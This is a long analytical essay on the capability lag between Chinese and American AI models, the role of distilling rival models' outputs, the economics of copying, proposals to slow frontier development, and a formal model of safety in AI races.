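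Open-weight and Chinese models are different categories, but they overlap heavily. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, and Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through an interface. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team behind one of them, WeirdML, found nearly the same lag for Chinese open models alone as for all open models, going back to July 2024. The relevant group here is developers who trained on a rival's outputs, and neither category matches it. ByteDance, for example, is Chinese, but neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named it as one of these developers.

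The table also includes two more recent estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject.

| Estimate | Who trails whom | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight behind closed | Many benchmarks combined | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | Many benchmarks combined | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese behind American | Five fields, some tests not public | 8 |
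| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
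| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Public tests and private ones

On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a competition mathematics exam, and 90% to 96% on graduate science questions. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, where it scored 46% to 79%. This is partly because two models that both score near 100% on an exam can't differ by much on it.

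*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across more tests, with open models' lag in 2026 almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The researchers set a threshold every 5 percentage points on each benchmark and counted the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. For example, R1 came out about 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the lag was about 4.3 months for each threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 was the first open one.

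Distillation could produce such a difference. A developer decides which questions to send to the teacher, and will naturally choose tasks like those in well-known tests. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones, often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. But a developer that never distilled would see the same difference if test questions had slipped into its training data, or if it had trained its model on similar tasks. The difference is good evidence that public benchmarks understate the lag, but it doesn't show why they do.

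The private test results may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath, one of the tests counted as private. Overall, Chinese developers seem to be six to eight months behind as of mid-2026, or four months on an estimate favorable to them.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by September. It fell because four American companies had released better models, while its own abilities stayed the same. A follower's model looks closest to the leaders on the day it is released, which is also when newspapers write about it.

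In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence said the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), comes from comparing DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one benchmark, LiveBench, with Anthropic's 83.4. A 3% difference in score doesn't measure how many months separate the two companies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations for a year while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

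### When the gap narrowed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing doesn't fit the official's claim very well. By SCSP's figures, Chinese developers closed 23 of the 26 points before February 2025. Anthropic's counts with dates are all from March 2026 or later, and the agencies trace the campaigns back only to late 2024. *How far behind are open models* also found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. So on most measures, the lag grew somewhat while the alleged collection became enormous. AISI's cyber results are the main exception.

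One reply is that Chinese researchers were already training on GPT-4's answers before anyone published counts, so the early narrowing may be partly due to leakage that nobody measured. Another is that leakage may have stopped the gap from widening further while American companies bought far more computing power. The second reply is plausible, but it supports a different claim from the one the official made. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, says the benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains from distillation.

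### Other explanations

Ho points out that a factor can explain a narrowing gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. A new method that both sides adopt improves everyone's models but leaves the gap unchanged.

Chinese developers prefer to credit their engineering, and that explanation has considerable merit. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Chan described DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which cuts the computing and memory a model needs to relate each token to the others. Z.ai has adopted it, and Moonshot has its own design, which handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. But these methods are published, so American companies can use them too. Ho adds that the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power.

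Ho applies the same reasoning to published research, and doubts that it favours followers much. This seems to underestimate the benefit to followers, because the company that is behind usually has more to learn. Knowing that an approach works spares a follower many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. Still, a follower has to work out the missing details and run its own training while the leaders keep advancing.

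The evidence on talent is mixed, but neither Ho nor Lambert describes a Chinese advantage that would explain how Chinese developers are catching up. By Ho's figures, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and many of the best Chinese researchers go to the United States and stay. Lambert thinks American and Chinese developers have very similar access to talent.

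Access to chips explains why there is a lag better than it explains why the lag narrowed. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Ho, and CNAS says China's deficit in computing power is large and growing. Some of the accused developers may have had more chips than outsiders assume. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the US government is right about this, the chips are a rival explanation to leakage for Kimi K3's performance.

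Data and distillation overlap so much that the distinction Reuters' sources drew between them may not be real. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* (2026), written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, says China has no comparable industry and that one team found local vendors' work too poor to use. Chinese labs therefore turned to American models for the same material. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Western labs distil from human experts, while Chinese labs distil from Western labs because that is far cheaper.

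Of these factors, distillation from a stronger model comes closest to helping only the developers who are behind, because the leader has no better model to learn from except its own unreleased ones. So even if leakage supplies only a small part of a Chinese model's ability, it could account for a larger part of the change in the gap.

### Independent estimates of the contribution

Ho's essay comes closest to an independent estimate. He thinks distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. He calls this a weak guess. Part of his evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods behind it, so he treats sixfold as an upper bound. He also uses DeepSeek's experiment with R1's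 outputs, in which the apparent saving was severalfold on graduate science questions and hundreds of times or more on mathematics. This spread suggests that one benchmark can't give the overall figure.

A saving in computing power can be converted into time, very roughly. If leakage divides the computing a developer needs by s, and the developer's supply grows by a factor g each year, then

months saved = 12 × log(s) ÷ log(g).

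Suppose the supply of computing power grows fourfold a year. A threefold saving is then worth about 9.5 months. That is longer than a lag of six to eight months, but it compares distillation with having no teacher at all. A developer that lost Claude could still use open-weight models, its own model's successful attempts or paid experts. If those alternatives already gave it a twofold saving, Claude's outputs would add only a factor of 1.5, worth about 3.5 months. Even that estimate is generous, because the formula assumes that computing power is the only thing holding the developer back.

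People who argue that leakage matters little mostly say that developers have alternatives. Beren accepts that a teacher's reasoning gives reinforcement learning a good start, but says a developer can manage without it by using more computing power. The usual obstacles are building varied practice environments and reliable checks that the model can't cheat. Beren works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, and so knows the practice first-hand but has a reason to defend it.

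Lambert reached a similar view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to Anthropic's February accusations. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges were so few that their effect on its next model would be negligible. MiniMax's and Moonshot's might have come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Even so, he didn't think distillation was crucial to their post-training, or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure. In July, Anthropic reported a much higher count for DeepSeek, which weakens the part of his argument that relied on small numbers. Lambert also argues that Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have influenced Kimi K3 much, which contradicts the agencies' account.

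Interconnected also expects only a temporary setback if access ends. It expects independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic hadn't caught those two larger companies distilling, but Anthropic has since accused both. If the attributions are right, the two companies evidently still wanted Claude's outputs despite having other data.

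None of these writers measured the lag with and without leakage. Their arguments and Ho's are most consistent with leakage shortening the lag by a few weeks to a few months, with the longer end applying to complicated agent tasks. The absence of any effect would be hard to reconcile with the laboratory results on distillation, while an effect of a year would require Chinese developers to be much worse at finding substitutes than their published work suggests.

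### The cost of using 151 million exchanges

This example compares the compute needed to train on leaked outputs with the compute needed to build a model. It assumes that each of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba contains 4,000 tokens, and that the student model trained on them uses 40 billion parameters for every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

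| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens collected | 151 million × 4,000 | About 600 billion |
| Training on them once | 6 × 40 billion × 600 billion | About 1.4 × 10^23 operations |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 operations |
| Training on the outputs as a share of pretraining | 1.4 × 10^23 ÷ 3.6 × 10^24 | About 4% |

The pretraining figure is realistic. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. The number of tokens per exchange is much less certain. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which would raise the share to 10% to 25%, and training on the material two or three times would multiply the share again. But a developer would discard much of the material. In an agent task, each request repeats most of the one before, so the amount of new text is smaller than the total.

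The repetition also lowers the price, because providers charge much less for text the model has already read. At list prices, AISI paid about $85 for 100 million tokens of simulated hacking with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, 600 billion tokens would cost about $500,000. If every token were newly written output, at an assumed $25 per million, they would cost $15 million. Resellers may charge more or less than the list price.

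The calculation leaves out most of a model's costs. The developer still has to pay for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, data preparation, staff and serving customers. Ho says that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

It also leaves out the compute the developer saved by not generating the material itself. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing 600 billion tokens with its own 40-billion-parameter model would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations. But a weaker model fails more often. If it needed ten attempts for each usable one, the total would be 4.8 × 10^23, or 13% of the pretraining run. If it needed a hundred, generating the material would take more compute than pretraining did.

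### Whether outputs replace chips

In February, Anthropic argued that distillation undermines export controls but also strengthens the case for them, because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". The illustration doesn't support the second claim if "extraction" means collecting outputs and training on them. Anthropic's own chips generate the answers, and training on them takes a small fraction of the computing used in pretraining. A developer with enough computing power to pretrain a 40-billion-parameter model would also have enough for this.

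Lambert describes access to an American model as a way of getting more computing power. Chinese developers often have money that they can't spend on chips, and generating training data through someone else's model is one of the few ways to use it. Lambert thinks getting round a ban on a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. In this respect outputs do replace chips, especially on hard tasks.

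Frontier models' outputs don't replace chips for the rest of the work. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing. Pretraining and serving customers also need chips. Ho's estimate leads to the same conclusion, because a severalfold saving is valuable but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage.

Anthropic is right that chip limits would still restrain a developer that distils, though mainly because they limit all its other work on the model, before and after distillation. Lambert, who is far less worried about distillation, agrees, and thinks restricting chips would have much more effect than trying to stop distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence cites Chinese progress as a reason to doubt that chip limits are useful at all, but that inference is weak as long as nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers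 would be with unlimited chips.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

If leakage matters a lot, the lag should grow after American companies tighten access, and there are early signs that it is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, reports that in September Mozilla had put open-weight models three to six months behind, and that the lag could now reach nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In October, Anthropic had described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning traces.

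This is weak evidence about leakage because several other things changed at the same time. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases for that reason. Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in a way that lowered Chinese models' positions. The nine-month figure is also a projection. A model released in November would mostly reflect data that its developer had collected months earlier, so defences introduced in October should hardly have affected it.

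Comparing developers with each other would give a clearer answer. If distillation is the main cause, companies that relied heavily on Claude should fall behind those that didn't, even with the same number of chips. If chips are the main cause, companies that had rented them abroad should fall behind whether or not they distilled. DeepSeek would be a useful case because it is moving its software to Huawei's chips, although the move itself could also slow it down.

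The other test is whether the lag is longer for abilities that rivals can't get from a model's public version. Hacking is the obvious example, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for it. A joint assessment in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect abilities that ordinary customers couldn't see.

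The Decoder takes this as support for the distillation allegations, arguing that Kimi K3 learned general skills from Claude's answers but couldn't learn hacking because Claude wouldn't demonstrate it. CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro weigh against this reading. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on CAISI's hacking test, but it also trailed by 34 points on rewriting programs and 33 on abstract puzzles, which providers don't block. It seems to have been behind on hard, unfamiliar tasks in general. Epoch puts the lag on furniture assembly, also an unrestricted skill, at about seven months, no shorter than the lag on hacking.

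The timing of the comparison is also a problem. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate didn't predict whether open models would match them. Kimi K3 came out three months later. With the usual lag, it should have matched models from between December 2025 and March 2026, not those from April. GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking score, which also puts it level with models from before the jump.

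The test becomes informative for Chinese models released from about December 2026, more than seven months after Mythos Preview. If they catch up with American models on ordinary programming but still can't match Mythos Preview's April hacking performance, leakage will look more important. Comparing hacking with an equally difficult skill that Claude demonstrates freely would help, since otherwise a long lag might mean only that hacking is hard.

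## How copying changes the pace of leaders and followers

A leading developer pays for research and training in advance, and it can charge the most for a new model while nobody else offers anything as good. If copying helps competitors catch up sooner, the developer can earn less from the model and has less reason to invest. But a competitor close behind can also take the developer's existing business, which gives the developer a reason to keep improving.

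### What an advance is worth

Suppose an advance costs 10 units of money to develop and earns 1.5 units a month until someone else can match it. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Earnings from the advance | Existing business saved | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month lead | 18 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 6-month lead | 9 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 6-month lead, and standing still would lose 4 of existing business | 9 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

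Halving the lead makes the advance unprofitable, unless the developer would lose customers by doing nothing. If its existing business is safe, the developer needs a lead of almost seven months to cover its costs. If doing nothing would cost it 4, a lead of four months is enough.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that leakage halves the lead. If leakage shortens a nine-month lead to seven, earnings fall from 13.5 to 10.5, which still covers the cost. Every advance would earn less, but the developer would drop only those that were barely profitable.

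The example also assumes that the leader's extra earnings stop on the day a rival catches up. In reality, a copy can take customers before it is as good as the original. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a leader that sells a model of quality q1 at price p1, and a rival that sells a distilled model of lower quality q2 at a lower price p2. A user who puts a value of s on each unit of quality gains sq − p from a model, and chooses the model with the larger gain. The leader keeps only the users for whom

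s ≥ (p1 − p2) ÷ (q1 − q2).

In one of their illustrations, the leader's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, the copy has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15, and s is spread evenly across users between 0 and 1. Before the copy arrives, the leader serves everyone with an s above 0.6, or 40% of the market. Afterwards the threshold rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, so the leader keeps only 10% of the market and loses three quarters of its sales. Users are better off, because the copy serves 60% of the market, and half of those people previously bought nothing.

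The leader can respond by releasing a cheaper model, which Sen and colleagues call self-distillation. If that model matches the copy's quality and price, and users prefer the established company when two offers are equal, the leader wins all of the rival's customers. In the illustration, this raises the leader's income per potential user from 0.06 to 0.14, after subtracting a release cost of 0.01. That is still below the 0.24 it earned before the copy appeared, so copying can reduce a leader's income even when the leader drives the copier out of the market. However, Sen and colleagues hold the leader's quality and price fixed, so we can't tell from their analysis whether a leader with less income does less research.

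Real Chinese models are closer substitutes than the copy in that illustration. Chan (2026) says they offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a lower price. But a shortage of chips limits how many customers Chinese developers can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 because it was running short of computing capacity, according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*. The shortage protects American companies less than it otherwise would, because Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough chips can serve the model.

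### Why close pursuit can speed up a leader

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the classic economic study of whether competition encourages or discourages innovation. Its explanation starts from the idea that a firm's reward for innovating is the difference between its profit if it innovates and its profit if it doesn't, and that competition changes both profits.

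In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm that is ahead earns 10 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. When competition is mild, two level firms might earn 4 each, so pulling ahead adds 6 and catching up adds 4. When competition is fierce, two level firms might earn only 1 each, so pulling ahead adds 9 and catching up adds 1. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to pull ahead and gives firms that are behind less reason to catch up.

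As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, following an upside-down U. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to break away, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up innovation. Most industries have a leader and a laggard when competition is strong, and more competition then mainly discourages the laggard from innovating. Aghion and colleagues found that the patents UK firms took out in the United States fitted these predictions well.

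Distillation makes catching up cheaper, which is different from making competition fiercer. It keeps firms level more often, which is when they have the most reason to try to pull ahead, but it also shortens the lead of any firm that does. The paper's results don't determine which effect is larger for AI. In its simplified model, a firm that is already ahead doesn't innovate, because the follower would automatically acquire the leader's previous technology. That is clearly wrong for AI, where the leading companies keep releasing better models despite the copying.

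The leading American AI companies already compete with each other. Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI and Google if it stopped improving, whatever Chinese developers did. Chinese copying therefore probably adds little to the pressure on American leaders to improve, although it adds more to the pressure on their prices.

The financial record of 2025 and 2026 fits this account. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. American developers also spend far more on computing. If copying had made advances unprofitable, as in the second row of the table,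 American developers should have cut back.

The figures don't rule out the possibility that the leaders would have invested even more without copying. Investors are also paying for profits they expect years from now, so six months' sales of one model may matter less to them than the example implies. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that a business model that depends on a few American companies keeping knowledge to themselves looks increasingly fragile. If investors come to agree, it could quickly affect research, because the leaders need a lot of outside money.

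### Whether a copier can take the lead

Copying speeds up a follower, but it may also tie the follower to the leader. The argument for this is:

1. Most of the follower's new capabilities come from the leader's outputs.
2. A model trained on another model's outputs can't become better than that model.
3. The follower therefore can't pass the leader by copying.
4. The follower gets better material to copy only when the leader releases a better model.
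5. The follower therefore slows down when the leader does.

American officials have asserted parts of this argument. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 21 July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He likened the Chinese models to counterfeit goods, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. Kratsios's April memo said that distilled models only appear to match American ones. Both remarks support the first premise at most. A counterfeiter needs an original to copy, but neither official said that Chinese progress would slow if American progress did.

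That conclusion would be awkward for the administration. President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. But if Chinese developers can only follow, they can't win by copying while American companies pause. The Substack essay *America First* points out this tension and argues that a developer racing to keep up with a leader can't necessarily take over when the leader slows. It concludes that the United States might be able to slow progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay says this is speculation, and its main evidence for Chinese dependence is a handful of posts on X.

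The second premise is true of pure copying. Sen and colleagues assume it in their model because a copy can't contain information that the original lacks. But developers rarely stop at copying. The automatic checks in reinforcement learning add information that the teacher didn't have, so a student can surpass its teacher on checkable tasks. Gradient Flow makes the weaker, more defensible claim that relying too much on distillation, instead of investing in sources of data, limits how capable a Chinese model can become. Cheap copying does give followers less reason to invest in those sources.

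The first premise is doubtful for the main Chinese developers. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese state academy, told Global Times that China's progress came from sustained innovation, infrastructure and a broad market. Global Times is a state newspaper and could be expected to print that, but people who think China depends on American help also credit its developers with ability. 80,000 Hours calls them inventive and notes that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree in China. *America First* says American developers have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

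Some of the remaining dependence doesn't come from leakage and would continue even if every false account were closed. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that a developer can be months behind without being worse at research. A Chinese developer may have to wait for an exclusive deal to end before it can buy something it needs and train on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the same delay in the market for training data. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer more widely and at much lower prices a few months later. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another.

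A follower could use the models it already has to help build better ones, which the fourth premise doesn't account for. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and CNAS cites this as a sign that distilled capabilities could soon help Chinese developers build the next generation of models. MiniMax's statement doesn't establish how much of the work the model did. But if a copied model becomes good enough to do AI research, the follower could improve it even if the leader released nothing more, though the follower would still need enough chips for the experiments.

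The argument is therefore only partly right. A developer that only copied could never lead, but the accused Chinese companies do much more than copy. They would slow down if American companies did, though probably not immediately or to a standstill.

### How much time a slowdown could gain

Opponents of a slowdown fear that it would give China the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". How justified this fear is depends on what Chinese developers could do by themselves.

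A simple model makes the connection clear. Let G be the follower's present lag in months, and X the counterfactual contribution of leakage. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction r of its present pace, while the follower's own research continues at the present pace. If the follower can build on everything it has copied, it draws level after

G ÷ (1 − r) months.

But copying may have carried the follower beyond the level that its own research and chips can support. In that case, it makes little progress of its own until its research has caught up with what it copied, and it draws level only after

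(G + X) ÷ (1 − r) months.

The table uses a seven-month lag and two values for leakage's contribution. The first is two months, which is within the range the evidence best supports. The second is 6.5 months, an estimate ChinaTalk cites from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

| Follower | Leader stops | Leader halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Can build on everything it copied | 7 months | 14 months |
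| Has to make up 2 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Has to make up 6.5 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |

Each month of progress that a follower gains from leakage can therefore let the leader safely stop for up to one more month, or proceed at half speed for up to two. The more the follower depends on leakage, the weaker the claim that pausing would give it the lead.

IFP calculated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation cuts that lead by half, or about 6.5 months. That figure is probably too high for the effect of losing access to closed models, because some of IFP's evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1 experiments, which don't account for the option of distilling from open-weight models instead.

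AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) reaches a similar result. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because so much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The group, which favours slowing down, gives no calculation for the one-year estimate. It adds that Chinese developers might steal the most advanced models soon after American companies built them, so slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead.

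A slowdown would more likely come from limits on what companies may use than from direct limits on their pace. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months of lead. A rule that halved the computing power American companies use to improve their models would therefore eventually shorten their lead by about 3.25 months. In ChinaTalk's view, such restrictions would remove a good part of the lead but not all of it.

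How much limits on AI development would shrink a lead depends on how strict they are. AI Futures Project suggests that, once AI can do all of a company's programming, the company should have to use 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5% for improving capabilities, and the group assumes that the safety research would improve them by as much again. If companies now use half of their computing power to improve their models (an invented figure), the rule would cut this effort to a fifth and set them back about 7.5 months. That would erase a seven-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well.

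In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants outside evaluators placed inside each leading AI company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown, and Kumari reports that he accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. On the figures above, the United States could gain between seven months and a little over a year by acting alone, so it would need China's cooperation for anything longer.

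Amodei calls for a crackdown on distillation, along with chip controls and tighter security, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The newspaper's commentator objects that he wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, but these aims are compatible, because a longer lead gives a country more time to slow down. If a crackdown ended leakage well before the slowdown began, the Chinese lag would grow from G to G + X, and the longer times in the table would no longer depend on whether Chinese developers could build on what they had copied. The objection is better as a warning about timing, since a slowdown that began before the crackdown took effect could use up more lead than American companies had.

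The state newspaper China Daily called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", and cited DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as evidence that American efforts to hold China back had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper's claim that China can do without American models supports the Americans who say they can't risk slowing down. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers support the opposite view, because the more those developers rely on Claude, the safer it is for Anthropic to slow down.

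Karpf doubts that Amodei's company should help set the pace, given that it is currently winning the race. A crackdown on distillation would help protect its lead. Sen and colleagues find that large enough penalties can stop distillation completely, but that the leader can then charge monopoly prices. Amodei's motives don't affect how much time a slowdown would gain, but independent estimates of Chinese developers' dependence on distillation would be more useful than estimates from a company that benefits from the answer.

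### Keeping the best models off the market

Leading companies could also keep developing models at full speed but wait longer before selling them. This would directly affect a follower that depends on copying, because it can't copy a model it can't query. ChinaTalk argues that if following American developers saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the balance between the two countries may hardly change. The public would get new models from both countries later.

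How much a leader loses by delaying a release depends on how the follower makes progress. In the earlier example, an advance earns the developer 1.5 a month during a 12-month lead. If the developer withholds the model for six months while an independent rival keeps working, it has only six months left to sell the model without competition, and earns 9. A rival that has to copy the model can't start until it goes on sale, so the developer still gets its full 12 months and earns 18, but six months later. A developer therefore loses less money by testing a model for longer if its rivals have to copy it.

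A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. *America First* notes that slower public releases needn't mean much slower progress inside the company. If the withheld model helps with research, only the leader benefits, and the gap between the companies may widen even if the gap between their public products stays the same. ChinaTalk suspects that something like this is already happening. Epoch AI measures the lag between public releases, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this is one writer's personal estimate.

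One of AI Futures Project's proposals would reverse this advantage. Companies would have to wait at least nine months after they finished training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then often have a model before its own developer could use it for research, which the group considers good for society because people would have time to adjust. But the rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If they could reach a new American model through resellers, they could use it to speed up their research while the company that built it had to wait. The proposal would work better with strict control over who can use new models.

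American policy has both restricted and promoted access to frontier models. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House so much that it created what amounts to a system of official approval for frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Thorbecke reports that Washington also abruptly cut off foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from the company's best models, but soon reversed the decision. In his April memo, Kratsios promised to help American companies make frontier AI "broadly accessible to users worldwide", according to a commentary from Fudan University (2026). Wide access earns money for the leaders and makes other countries more reliant on American technology, but it gives rivals more to copy.

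Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. If a Chinese company built one soon after that deadline, it would suggest that withholding a model gains little time. It wouldn't prove that the company had worked independently, because the company could have copied general programming skills from Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sells to the public, and developed the hacking skills itself.

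Beijing, too, is considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*. If it imposes them, American companies that train on Chinese models' outputs, as Thinking Machines did, would have to find newer teacher models elsewhere. They could keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

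## How a shorter lead affects caution and the balance of power

A developer that is well ahead can use part of its lead to test a model before releasing it. With a rival close behind, the developer may skip some tests, and the rival may skip even more. This is the main reason to fear that leakage makes AI more dangerous by shortening the lead. Economists and political scientists who have modeled such races mathematically disagree about whether a closer race is always worse.

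### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

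Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To beat a leader with safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The laggard has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

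s = Δ ÷ e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ ÷ e. The table applies this to an invented lead of 0.6, to half that lead, and to seven ninths of it.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.6 | Lead of 0.467 (seven ninths) | Lead of 0.3 (half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 53% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 42% | 63% |
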